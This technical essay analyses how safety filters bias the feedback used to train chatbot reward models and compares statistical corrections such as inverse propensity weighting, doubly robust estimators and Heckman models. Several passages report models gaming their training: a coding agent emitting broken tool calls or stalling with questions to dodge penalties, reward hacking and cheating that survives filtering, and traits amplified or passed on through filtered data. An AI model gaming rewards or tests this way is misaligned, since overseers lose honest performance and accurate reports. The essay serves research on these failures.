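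Hu and colleagues ran the same 1,250 conversations through different arrangements of one filter, and their test gives a sense of the size of the change. In 498 conversations, filtering only the reply gave the user a safe and relevant answer where filtering only the prompt did not, and the reverse happened in 25. A developer who had collected feedback behind the prompt filter and then moved it to the reply would have many useful answers that no user had rated. The set's many harmful prompts inflate the number. On ToxicChat, a public set of 5,654 user prompts, the counts were 529 and 63, or about 9% and 1%.

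A developer can argue that new feedback will soon fill the gap. Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, and users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit. For a chatbot with that much traffic, the reward model would be wrong about newly permitted replies for a few days at most. But this works only if the company is willing to let users be the first to judge those replies. That is reasonable for answers about painkiller doses that an overcautious filter had blocked, but much less so for material the company had good reason to withhold, where loosening the filter was itself the mistake.

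### When the reward model scores outputs before the filter

If training doesn't apply the live filter, the reward model has to score kinds of replies that no user has rated. It therefore has to extrapolate, even if the filter never changes.

Training and selection both favor replies with high scores, so the reward model's overestimates matter most. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n replies and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose 2% of replies are of a blocked kind that the reward model greatly overrates. The system chooses such a reply whenever one appears among the samples, which happens 2% of the time with one sample, 28% with 16 (1 − 0.98^16) and 73% with 64. Experiments in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that selection exploited the reward model's errors more visibly when the model had learned from fewer examples, possibly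 because its errors then varied more sharply between replies. A filter similarly leaves the reward model with few examples on particular subjects.

The obvious repair is to put the filter inside the training loop. The developer runs each training reply through the live filter and gives blocked replies the fixed value c, as in the formula for V, so the reward model scores only replies that pass. This setup matches deployment and makes the case for training on passed outputs most consistent.

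Blocked replies need to receive a value in training rather than be discarded. Cursor's developers initially discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. According to Jackson and colleagues, the model learned to emit broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided the bad reward. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1. A task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, so the model does better if its attempt is discarded, which counts as zero. The developers fixed this by including the broken requests as negative examples. A chatbot whose blocked replies are left out of training could likewise learn to get blocked to avoid poor ratings.

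Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell until the developers changed the reward. A clarifying question passes any safety filter, as a refusal does, so this problem can arise even when the filter blocks nothing. In both cases the developers noticed because they were monitoring the model in live use.

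Putting the filter in the training loop has its own risk, because it gives the chatbot more reward for replies that pass, including harmful replies worded so that the filter misses them. How serious this risk is depends on how many harmful replies the filter misses to begin with.

### When the filter is wrong

The test by Hu and colleagues allows a direct count because annotators labelled every reply, including those the filter blocked. The results below are from when the filter checked only replies.

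| Annotators' judgement | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| Safe | 104 | 1,100 | 1,204 |
| Total | 120 | 1,130 | 1,250 |

The filter missed 30 of the 46 harmful replies, and 87% of the replies it blocked were safe. Harmful replies made up 3.7% of the total before filtering and 2.7% afterwards. The share of conversations ending in a safe and relevant answer fell from 94.0% without the filter to 85.7% with it, a difference of 104 conversations, so all the safe replies it blocked were also relevant. These results weaken the claim that filtering keeps approval of harm out of the data, though the rates don't describe ordinary traffic.

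Filters made for other purposes also let some bad examples through. *Countdown-Code* (2026) built a training set from another model's solutions to number puzzles, and after filtering, about 1.2% of the examples still showed that model cheating on the test.

Even if few harmful replies get past the filter, their share can grow if users like them. Developers usually train a chatbot to raise its reward while paying a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from its starting behaviour. At the optimum, each reply's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Suppose these harmful replies make up 1% of outputs and their reward is higher than that of other replies by 1, which corresponds to users preferring them 73% of the time. With β = 0.2, their odds rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148, and their share goes from 1%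 to 60%. Real training stops short of this optimum but moves in the same direction, and a filter that missed these replies before will continue to miss most of them.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, demonstrated the effect with a model whose better answers tended to carry an unwanted trait. Raters chose those answers for their quality, and the reward model learned to favour the trait as well. In pairs with otherwise similar content, it scored the answer with the trait higher 76.9% of the time. Training then raised the share of outputs with the trait from 19% to 100%. When the researchers made answers with and without the trait equally good, training did not amplify it. They had deliberately linked quality to the trait, so the experiment shows how far amplification can go but not how often it happens by accident.

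A defender of uncorrected training can answer that the blocked outputs didn't cause this problem, because the harmful replies passed, users saw them, and the reward model estimated the users' approval accurately. The developer lacks a separate judgement of harm on the outputs that passed. Reweighting might even make the problem worse. In the table, harmful replies had a 65% chance of passing and safe ones 91%, so weighting each reply by one over its chance of passing would count a surviving harmful reply about 1.4 times as much as a surviving safe one.

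### When each round trains on the last round's survivors

A company that trains each chatbot on feedback about the previous one repeats the selection many times. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a model's owner selects outputs for training and releases the new model, and the public then selects which of its outputs go into the next dataset. Both selections follow the Bradley-Terry model.

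A simplified version with one selector shows the speed. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are detailed and half are brief, and detailed ones have a reward higher by 1. In each round the selector draws two replies at random and keeps the preferred one, and the next model reproduces the mixture of kept replies. If p is now the share of detailed replies, the next share is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.73

A mild preference for longer replies raises their share from 50% to 62%, 72%, 82%, 89% and then 93% over five rounds, nearly eliminating brief ones. A filter that always blocks a kind of reply removes it from the training data in one round.

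Falahati and colleagues proved that when the owner and the public have entirely different favourites, everything outside the owner's favourites disappears exponentially fast, and the public's preferences only decide which of the owner's favourites remain. When the two agree, variety is still lost because the outputs concentrate on the shared favourites. In a sense, the argument from an unchanged filter becomes true under this loop, because the chatbot gradually stops writing what the filter would block. But if most blocked replies are safe, as in the table above, it also stops writing useful ones, and later data will contain little evidence that users ever wanted them.

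The proof assumes that each model exactly reproduces its training data and that the original data eventually become a negligible share of the total. Developers can avoid the second condition. Earlier work cited in the paper found that adding new data to the old can prevent this kind of collapse, while replacing the old data speeds it up. Saved versions of a model can also help restore lost skills. In one branch of the training by Raj and colleagues, a second round cut a reading-comprehension score in Indian languages from 50 to 18 because the new reward didn't protect that skill. A third round that imitated the saved first-round model brought the score back to 47.

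Repeated training on a model's outputs doesn't usually strengthen a trait. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) trained models on documents that earlier versions had written, and the trait under study grew in only 12 of 270 trials. In the clearest cases, it grew when each round used 30 sampled documents but held steady or faded with 50. This makes random drift less of a concern, but it doesn't rule out growth when users prefer the trait, the situation Hahm and colleagues studied.

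A trait can also persist when the filter blocks every output that expresses it. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, gave a model a harmless preference, had it produce unrelated data, and trained a fresh copy of the original model only on what passed a strict filter. They repeated the last two steps to produce ten generations. The starting models expressed the preference in every test answer. The first generation did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, compared with none of 300 answers from the untouched original. When the researchers removed the standard instructions from the test, the tenth generation never showed the preference, although measurements inside the model still detected it. A developer who tested only behaviour this way could have concluded that filtering had removed the preference.

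These figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers picked because a large share of their data passed the filter. Among eight starting models that differed only in their random seed and expressed the preference equally often, that share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. A safety filter might similarly pass very different shares of the outputs from two versions of a chatbot that look the same in tests.

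*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives a reason to worry less about this kind of transfer, which it attributes to low-rank fine-tuning, a method that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters while leaving the original ones unchanged. According to Vo and colleagues' summary, the transfer vanished when training updated the whole model. They note that another group also found it reliably only with low-rank training but regarded this as a clue to the mechanism. Either way, developers who use low-rank fine-tuning remain exposed. Ordinary prose can also carry a preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained models on paraphrases that had passed aggressive checks for faithfulness to the original text. The trained models' preference for what the paraphrasing model favoured still rose by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference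 transferred even when the text contradicted it.

All of these experiments trained a language model directly on filtered text, and none trained a reward model on filtered ratings. They are most relevant to companies that train their next chatbot to imitate filtered transcripts. Two more experiments suggest that what the filter examines matters as much as how strict it is. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, researchers trained models on 146 solutions to coding problems after removing every solution that cheated and checking many of the rest by hand. One model still cheated more after training, while two others that had cheated often from the start cheated less. The training examples included the reasoning behind each honest solution, and about a third of that reasoning stated an intention to pass the tests. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*,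 researchers removed dialogues with harmful advice from examples about gaming evaluations, but models trained on the rest still showed other misaligned behaviour. In both cases the filter removed what it was designed to catch, and the models learned from something else in the remaining text.

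## The case for reweighting by the probability of passing

Reweighting uses the same ratings as uncorrected training but counts some more heavily. If replies of a certain kind pass the filter half the time, each one that passes counts twice, once for itself and once for a similar reply that was blocked. The case for reweighting is strongest when the developer runs the filter and can record every output's chance of passing, including how that chance depends on information the reward model doesn't receive.

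### The inverse propensity estimator

Let q(x, y) be the propensity of reply y to prompt x, and suppose the chatbot writes N replies. The inverse propensity estimate of the average reward is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ s × r / q(x, y)

A blocked reply has s = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, so its missing rating doesn't matter. Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper on survey sampling.

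To see why the estimate is unbiased, take the expected value of one term for a given prompt and reply. Under selection on observables, s and r are independent once x and y are fixed, so the expectation of their product splits in two:

E[s × r / q | x, y] = P(s=1 | x, y) × E[r | x, y] / q(x, y) = E[r | x, y]

Reweighting divides the feedback r on each passing output by the propensity, which is the output's probability of passing given its observed features. In expectation, the probability of passing cancels the propensity, so averaging over everything the chatbot writes gives E[r], the overall average that unweighted data estimate with bias. This calculation separates the probability of passing from the expected feedback, which requires selection on observables: passing must be independent of the feedback given the observed features. Dividing by the propensity also requires positivity, meaning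 that every output has a nonzero probability of passing.

For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 replies always pass and users rate them 0.8. The other 400 name a prescription drug, the filter passes each with probability one half, and users would rate them 0.5. The true average is 0.68. About 200 of the drug replies pass, so the unweighted average of the 800 passed replies is 0.725. If each passed drug reply counts twice, the estimate is (600 × 0.8 + 200 × 2 × 0.5)/1,000 = 0.68.

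### Normalised, clipped and doubly robust versions

The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. Suppose that by chance only 190 of the drug replies pass. The weights then add up to 980, so the plain estimate is 670/1,000 = 0.67 and the self-normalised one is 670/980 = 0.684. The self-normalised estimate has a small bias that disappears in large samples. It doesn't use N, so it still works after truncation, provided each surviving record includes its propensity. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) proposes dividing by a blend of N and the sum of the weights, with the mixture chosen from the data.

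Large weights make all these estimates noisy. As a rough guide, the variance grows with the range of the inverse propensities (*Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, 2016), and it has no upper limit as propensities approach zero (*Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, 2015). Clipping reduces the noise by setting a maximum weight, but it brings back some of the bias. With a maximum of 20, a reply with a 1% chance of passing counts 20 times instead of 100, so such replies contribute only a fifth of what they should. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) found self-normalising more effective in practice.

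The doubly robust version adds a model m(x, y) that predicts the rating from the text:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [m(x, y) + s × (r − m(x, y)) / q(x, y)]

The model predicts a rating for every reply, and the weighted ratings correct the model's errors. Suppose the model correctly predicts 0.8 for ordinary replies but predicts 0.7 for drug replies, which is 0.2 too high. The average prediction is 0.76. The 200 drug replies that passed each have an error of −0.2 and a weight of 2, which lowers the estimate by 0.08 to the correct 0.68. If instead the model is right and the propensities are wrong, the errors average zero, so the wrong weights do not bias the estimate. If both are wrong, because the model predicts 0.7 for drug replies and the developer believes that 80% of them pass, the estimate is 0.71 instead of 0.68.

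For systems that choose an action and observe its reward, Dudík, Langford and Li proved in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) that the method is accurate when either model is good. They also found that it had lower variance than earlier methods. For filtered feedback, the developer also needs the text of each blocked reply to compute m(x, y), so a log that keeps only the prompt and some harm scores isn't enough.

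### The weighted Bradley-Terry loss

To train a reward model on weighted pairs, the developer multiplies each pair's loss by its weight:

loss = −Σ (1/q_i) × ln[1/(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))]

q_i is the probability that both replies in pair i pass the filter. If the filter judges the two replies independently and passes them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the pair passes 40% of the time and has a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5. Self-normalising the weights doesn't change the trained model, because dividing the loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum.

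If the filter's decision depends only on the text and the reward model is well specified, weighted and unweighted training converge to the same rewards, and the weights only add noise. Weighting helps when the model is misspecified. In the earlier straight-line example, only a tenth of the most detailed replies passed the filter. Giving each reply that passed a weight of 10 cuts the line's error on the most detailed replies from 0.40 to 0.10. Weighting can't remove the remaining error because the model can still only fit a straight line.

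Weighting can also remove the bias from a filter that uses account history, if the developer knows how the filter treats each account. In the two-group example, the filter passed 80% of pairs from clean accounts and 20% from flagged ones, so the weights are 1.25 and 5.

| Group | Surviving pairs | Weight | Weighted pairs | Weighted choices of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accounts | 4,000 | 1.25 | 5,000 | 4,500 |
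| Flagged accounts | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Total | 5,000 | | 10,000 | 6,000 |

The weighted share preferring A is 0.60, the true figure, so the reward model learns the true gap of 0.41. The model does not need the account history as input, because the team that runs the filter could attach a weight to each pair and keep the history private.

Suppose the developer knows only that half of all pairs survive. Every surviving pair gets a weight of 2, so A wins 7,800 of 10,000 weighted pairs and the share stays at 0.78. Estimating the propensity from the text gives the same answer, because every pair contains the same text. The doubly robust version also gives 0.78, since its rating model learned from the same surviving choices and also lacks the account history. This method still works if one of its two models is wrong, but here the missing history makes both wrong.

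A developer may record only some of what drives selection. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how much weighting helps in such a case. They gave 1,000 arithmetic tasks to the language model GLM-5.3, changed an intermediate value in each, and checked whether the model's answer changed correctly. It did so on 50.7% of all tasks but on 58.1% of those whose original version the model had solved, so an evaluator who kept only the solved tasks would overestimate the rate by 7.4 percentage points. Weighting the solved tasks by their estimated chance of being solved, based on the number of operations in each, removed only 23% to 34% of this gap. The tasks were selected by correctness rather than by a safety filter, but the test is informative because the researchers knew the true rate.

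Tests on reward models have given mixed results. Wang and colleagues hid part of the feedback in three preference datasets and measured R², the share of the variation in true preferences that a reward model explained.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
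| Stabilised doubly robust | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 |

Inverse propensity weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer, and the ordinary doubly robust method did worse on two of the three datasets. The simulation put both methods at a disadvantage because users' chance of reacting depended on whether they liked the reply, which violates the assumption of selection on observables, and because the weighted methods counted every reply without a reaction as disliked.

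### Why a fixed threshold defeats the weights

Every reply below a fixed threshold passes with probability 1 and gets a weight of 1, so weighted training is identical to unweighted training. If users rate 5% of the replies they see, every weight becomes 20, which also changes nothing. Replies above the threshold would need an infinite weight, but none are in the data.

A developer who estimates propensities from logs might not notice that a fixed threshold makes every true propensity 0 or 1. Logistic regression never predicts a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so it might give a reply just below the threshold, which always passes, a propensity of 0.6 and one just above it, which never passes, 0.4. The first reply would get a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, as though it might have been blocked. This weighting would extrapolate from borderline replies that passed to replies that the filter always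 blocks.

In the earlier example, 900 passed replies are rated 0.70 and 100 blocked ones are worth 0.20, so the true average is 0.65. The self-normalised estimate is 0.70, the same as with no correction. The plain estimate is 900 × 0.70/1,000 = 0.63, which equals the lower of Manski's two bounds because leaving the blocked replies out of the sum is the same as rating each one 0.

### How much missing outputs can cost

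Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, analysed this problem for systems such as product recommenders. A policy is a rule that assigns each action y a probability π(y | x) in context x. The logging policy π₀ produced the data, and the developer wants to estimate the value of a different policy π. For a chatbot, x is the prompt, y is the reply, and the logging policy is the old chatbot plus its filter. The inverse propensity estimate weights each logged reward by π(y | x)/π₀(y | x).

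An action is unsupported in a context if the logging policy never takes it there. Writing U(x) for the set of unsupported actions and δ(x, y) for an action's average reward, Sachdeva and colleagues proved that

bias = −E[Σ over y in U(x) of π(y | x) × δ(x, y)]

The proof follows from the cancellation above. Each supported action contributes the correct amount, π₀ × (π/π₀) × δ = π × δ, to the expected estimate, and each unsupported action contributes nothing. In the chatbot example, a tenth of the replies are unsupported and their average rating is 0.20, so the bias is −0.1 × 0.20 = −0.02.

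Because the estimator treats missing rewards as zero, the bias depends on where zero lies on the rating scale. If the developer subtracts 1 from every rating, the true average becomes −0.35 but the estimate becomes −0.27, which is 0.08 too high. On this scale, a chatbot that wrote only blocked replies would get an estimate of 0, the highest possible score.

A developer who trains a chatbot to maximise the estimate can therefore end up with a bad one. Sachdeva and colleagues define a policy's support divergence as the probability that it takes an unsupported action, averaged over contexts. Their theorem covers any set of candidate policies that includes the logging policy. For some pattern of rewards between r_min and r_max, even unlimited data can lead the method to choose a policy that falls short of the best one by at least

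(r_max − r_min) × (largest support divergence among the candidates)

If rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst case occurs when every supported action has a reward of 0 and every unsupported action has a reward of 1. Every candidate policy then has an estimated reward of 0, so the method may return the logging policy, whose true expected reward is 0, even though another candidate has a true expected reward equal to its support divergence.

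They illustrate the theorem with rewards between −1 and 0, a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If the bad policy's support divergence is 0.6, it takes unsupported actions 60% of the time. When each of those actions earns −1, the estimate omits their contribution of −0.6 and values the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one. With a larger divergence, the bad policy can look better than the good one. One such policy is enough to mislead the method, and a chatbot in training can become any of a vast number of candidate policies.

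*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that the self-normalised estimate also becomes biased without full support. Training on it can favour policies that move away from the data, because this shrinks the sum of the weights in the denominator.

### Three remedies and how they performed

Sachdeva and colleagues compared three remedies. The first restricts the actions by setting the probability of every unsupported action to zero and rescaling the rest. This makes the estimate unbiased, but the new policy can never take an unsupported action, even if it would be the best one. The system must also check every action against the old logging policy while it runs, and against all earlier logging policies after several rounds of training. A chatbot would have to keep the old filter permanently.

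The second remedy extrapolates the rewards by adding a predicted reward for each unsupported action. The bias then depends only on the errors in those predictions. A conservative developer can always predict the lowest possible reward, which is the same as making no correction if the scale starts at 0. Developers can also fit a regression model to the observed rewards and use it to predict the missing ones. The doubly robust estimator does this automatically, because s is always 0 for a blocked reply, which leaves only the prediction m(x, y). For those replies it is no longer doubly robust, since correct propensities can't make up for a bad prediction.

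The third remedy allows only policies with a low support divergence. Developers can estimate the divergence from the log, because the average weight and the support divergence add up to 1 in expectation. In the chatbot example, 900 weights of 1 across 1,000 replies average 0.9, so about 10% of replies are unsupported. In practice, the researchers enforced the limit by adding a constant to every observed reward. Unsupported actions still count as zero, so the constant makes supported actions more attractive.

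The experiments used two datasets for which the researchers knew the reward of every action. In CIFAR10, which contains small images in ten classes, each action was a guess at an image's class, and a correct guess earned a reward of 1. In a dataset of credit-card transactions, eight recorded features served as the rewards for eight actions. The logging policies were neural networks, and the researchers removed support by setting every action probability below 0.01 to zero.

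Uncorrected inverse propensity training got worse on both datasets as the share of unsupported actions grew, and it did much worse when rewards ranged from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Restricting the actions also performed poorly, probably because it often removed the best ones. Policy restriction and the doubly robust method did well on both datasets. The doubly robust method got much worse when the researchers gave its regression model fewer input features, while policy restriction, which has no regression model, was unaffected. With its constant chosen from logged data, policy restriction was 88.4% accurate on CIFAR10 when 43% of actions were unsupported and 84.7% when 81% were.

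Sachdeva and colleagues recommend policy restriction, especially when the regression model may be wrong. Chatbot developers already do something similar when they penalise a chatbot for moving away from its starting behaviour. But that penalty measures distance from the chatbot's unfiltered behaviour, which included the replies that the filter blocked, so it doesn't specifically discourage those replies. A developer would need a separate limit on how often the new chatbot writes text that the old filter would block.

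None of the three remedies determines the missing rewards. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, argue that logged data alone generally can't remove the bias when many actions are unsupported. Their algorithm uses the log for actions with plenty of data and tries out only the others. The exploration part of its error bound then grows with the square root of the number of poorly covered actions, instead of all actions.

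### What a few random labels buy

A filter that lets a few blocked replies be rated at random satisfies positivity. Suppose the developer picks 5 of the 100 blocked replies at random and has paid annotators rate them. Each has a propensity of 0.05 and counts 20 times, so the expected estimate is

(900 × 0.70 + 5 × 20 × 0.20)/1,000 = 0.65

The bias is gone, but the estimate is noisier. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted ratings that would give about the same precision:

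n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw²

Here the weights add up to 900 + 5 × 20 = 1,000 and their squares to 900 + 5 × 400 = 2,900. The developer has 905 ratings, but the effective sample size is 1,000,000/2,900, or about 345. It rises quickly as more of the blocked replies are labelled.

| Blocked replies labelled | Weight of each | Ratings collected | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 901 | 92 |
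| 5 | 20 | 905 | 345 |
| 20 | 5 | 920 | 714 |
| 50 | 2 | 950 | 909 |
| 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Almost all the noise comes from the five labelled outputs with large weights. If the ratings are thumbs-up or thumbs-down, each thumbs-up among these five adds 0.02 to the estimate. Annotators have a 33% chance of liking none of them, which would put the estimate at 0.63, and a 20% chance of liking exactly two, which would put it at 0.67. The estimate is still typically closer to the truth than the uncorrected 0.70. Clipping the weights at 10 would raise the effective sample size to about 645 but move the self-normalised estimate to 0.67.

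*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* follows earlier advice to reject an estimate when the effective sample size is below 1% of the actual sample size. The example passes easily at 38%. But this check can't detect missing support, because a filter with a fixed threshold and no random labels has equal weights and therefore an effective sample size of 100%. The average weight can reveal missing support if the developer has a count of the blocked replies.

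Five labels may be enough to correct an average, but a reward model has to score individual replies. If the 100 blocked replies include medical advice, violent fiction and malware, five ratings won't show which kinds users value. A large network could also memorise the five ratings. Once it predicts every training choice with near certainty, every pair's loss is close to zero, so reweighting the losses has little effect.

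Accidental randomness is less useful than deliberate randomness. When an outage lets replies through unfiltered, the developer has to estimate each reply's probability of getting through this way, and outages may be more likely at busy times, when users ask different questions. With deliberate sampling, the developer sets the probability and can record it with each rating.

### Weights for a chatbot that has changed

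Researchers have used weighted reward models mainly to correct for changes in the chatbot. As training changes the chatbot's replies, the reward model has to score text unlike the pairs it learned from, which the initial chatbot wrote. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed pausing the training, retraining the reward model on the same pairs with new weights, and then continuing. The weight of a pair with replies A and B is

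w = [π_new(A | x) × π_new(B | x)] / [π_old(A | x) × π_old(B | x)]

The method gives more weight to pairs that the current chatbot is more likely to write, and it requires no new labels. Ackermann and colleagues proved that, for a given current chatbot, a reward model trained with these weights approaches the best available fit as the amount of data grows, with an error bound proportional to the largest weight. Unweighted training lacks this guarantee when the reward model is misspecified.

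The experiments tested the method on summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. A larger reward model replaced human judges in labelling the training pairs and comparing the final outputs with reference answers. The table shows the share of comparisons won after standard reinforcement learning and after three stages of the new method, which involve retraining the reward model twice.

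| Task and model | Standard training | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the other rows comes from a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano was the judge instead, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

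The weights probably didn't produce most of this gain. At each stage the researchers also changed the penalty for drifting, so that it measured distance from the latest chatbot instead of the original one. In a separate single-run comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and two stages of the full method reached 68.6%. That 1.1-point difference is smaller than the usual variation between runs, about 3 points. Three stages of the full method reached 71.7%.

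The weights were also almost equal. To limit the noise, the researchers capped the ratio at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001, so no pair's weight could exceed 1.0023. A pair that had become 10⁴³ times less likely would still get a weight of about 0.91. Weights closer to the full ratios, with a power of up to 0.03, gave win rates of 70.0% to 74.3%, compared with 74.4% for the original setting and 64.4% for standard training. The researchers used the full weights only in a demonstration with a two-dimensional action and a tiny reward model. In that demonstration, the corrected method came close to the best possible policy in three stages, while standard training stalled.

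Weighting by a policy ratio shifts the data towards what the new chatbot writes, while weighting by an inverse propensity shifts it towards what the filter removed. Policy ratios are also easier to compute, because a language model can calculate the probability of any text. That probability is always above zero, so the ratio never requires dividing by zero. A safety filter with a fixed threshold can give some texts a zero probability of passing, which leaves their inverse propensity undefined.

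A developer may need both corrections. Suppose the old chatbot wrote a reply 2% of the time, the filter passed it half the time, and the new chatbot writes it 6% of the time. The policy ratio is 3 and the filter weight is 2, so a rating of that reply should count 6 times. The policy ratio alone is not enough because the log contains only the replies that passed the filter. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in a public summarisation dataset, where the model that supplied the probabilities got them wrong because it had learned from a filtered subset.

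Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, apply weights to a different change, between the training data and the conditions of use. Both their weights and the policy ratio can be multiplied by a filter weight, but that weight doesn't exist for a reply that the filter always blocks, however often the new chatbot would write it.

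## The case for modelling the filter and the feedback together

The Heckman correction is meant for cases that reweighting can't handle, where unrecorded information affects both the filter's decision and the user's opinion. It fits one statistical model to the filter's decisions and the users' feedback, then uses the relationship between them to estimate how users would have rated all outputs. The developer has to make assumptions about the unrecorded information and, in practice, also needs an instrument, a variable that changes whether an output passes but doesn't affect the feedback it would get.

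### The two equations

The selection equation describes the filter:

s = 1 if a + u > 0, and s = 0 otherwise

The score a comes from recorded information, such as the prompt and reply, and u is the unseen influence on the filter's decision. The outcome equation describes the feedback:

r = f(x, y) + ε

Here f is the reward the developer wants to know, and ε is the unseen influence on the rating. As before, u and ε are jointly normal with means of zero, standard deviations of 1 and σ, and correlation ρ.

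Under joint normality, ε equals ρσu plus a remainder unrelated to u. An output passes only if u is greater than −a, and the average of a standard normal variable above −a is φ(a)/Φ(a). The remainder averages zero, which gives the bias term introduced earlier:

E[r | x, y, s=1] = f(x, y) + ρσλ(a), where λ(a) = φ(a)/Φ(a)

Economists call λ the inverse Mills ratio. It approaches zero as passing becomes certain and grows without limit as passing becomes rare.

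Suppose a filter is more likely to block replies to people who have often asked about drugs. Many of these people are nurses and pharmacists, who rate detailed replies more highly than others do. This unobserved difference between users makes a reply less likely to pass but raises its rating, so ρ is negative. The table uses ρ = −0.5 and σ = 1, and assumes that every reply would average 3.5 on a five-point scale if the filter blocked nothing.

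| Share of replies that pass | λ | Bias | Average observed rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.195 | −0.10 | 3.40 |
| 50% | 0.80 | −0.40 | 3.10 |
| 20% | 1.40 | −0.70 | 2.80 |

If replies about recipes pass the filter 90% of the time and replies about overdoses pass 20%, the overdose replies look 0.60 points worse, although users value both equally. A chatbot trained on these ratings would wrongly learn to avoid a sensitive topic.

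### Two ways to estimate the model

The two-step procedure first fits a probit model of the filter to all outputs, both passed and blocked. A probit gives the probability of passing as Φ(a), where a is usually a weighted sum of recorded features. The developer uses the fitted values of a to calculate λ for each passed output. The second step regresses the observed ratings on the reply's features and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the rest of the regression estimates f. To score a new reply, the developer uses f and leaves out the λ term.

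Separating ρ from σ takes one more calculation, because ratings of replies that passed the filter vary less than ratings of all replies would. In the example, the variance of ε among passed replies with a 20% pass rate is about 0.8 instead of 1. The procedure adds back the missing 0.2, which equals (ρσ)² × λ(λ + a). It then divides the coefficient on λ by the corrected standard deviation to get ρ.

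The alternative is to estimate both equations at once by maximising their joint likelihood. Writing e for (r − f)/σ, the log likelihood is

Σ over blocked outputs of ln Φ(−a) + Σ over passed outputs of [ln φ(e) − ln σ + ln Φ((a + ρe)/√(1 − ρ²))]

A blocked output contributes only the probability of a block to the likelihood, while a passed output contributes the probability density of its rating multiplied by the probability that an output with that rating would pass. In the example, a reply with an overall pass rate of 20% has a 6% chance of passing if its rating is one point higher than expected, and a 35% chance if it is one point lower.

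Maximum likelihood and the two-step procedure often agree. The *heckman* entry in the manual for Stata, a statistics package, applies both to a fictional dataset of 2,000 women, of whom 1,343 work. An extra year of education adds 0.99 to the hourly wage by maximum likelihood and 0.98 by the two-step procedure. The estimates of ρ are 0.70 and 0.67, respectively.

The joint likelihood uses the data more efficiently but is harder to maximise, because it can have several peaks. Cook, Lee and Newberger (2021), in *On identification and estimation of Heckman models*, give an example in which Stata's standard command misses the highest peak unless the user starts the search near it. For any fixed ρ, the likelihood has a single peak in the other parameters, so an analyst can try many values of ρ and compare the results.

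Howe found that a flexible neural outcome network could absorb the correction early in training, which left an estimated ρ of 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. Howe fixed this by holding ρ at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 passes through the data. Howe recommends the two-step procedure, which didn't need such a schedule, as the default.

### Thumbs, ratings and pairwise choices

To apply the method to a reward model, the developer adds blocked outputs to the training data for the first equation. These outputs don't need ratings, but they do need the same features as the passed outputs. If the company kept no records of blocked outputs, the developer can't fit the first equation and has to get the probabilities of passing from another source.

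A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also requires a different second equation. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, list the use of the two-step correction with yes-or-no outcomes among its common misapplications in criminology, along with miscalculated values of λ and wrong standard errors. The usual replacement is a bivariate probit with selection, which Van de Ven and Van Praag introduced in 1981 in a study of health insurance. Stata's *heckprobit* sets out its likelihood, which assigns each output one of three probabilities:

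- blocked: Φ(−a)
- passed, thumbs-up: Φ₂(f, a; ρ)
- passed, thumbs-down: Φ₂(−f, a; −ρ)

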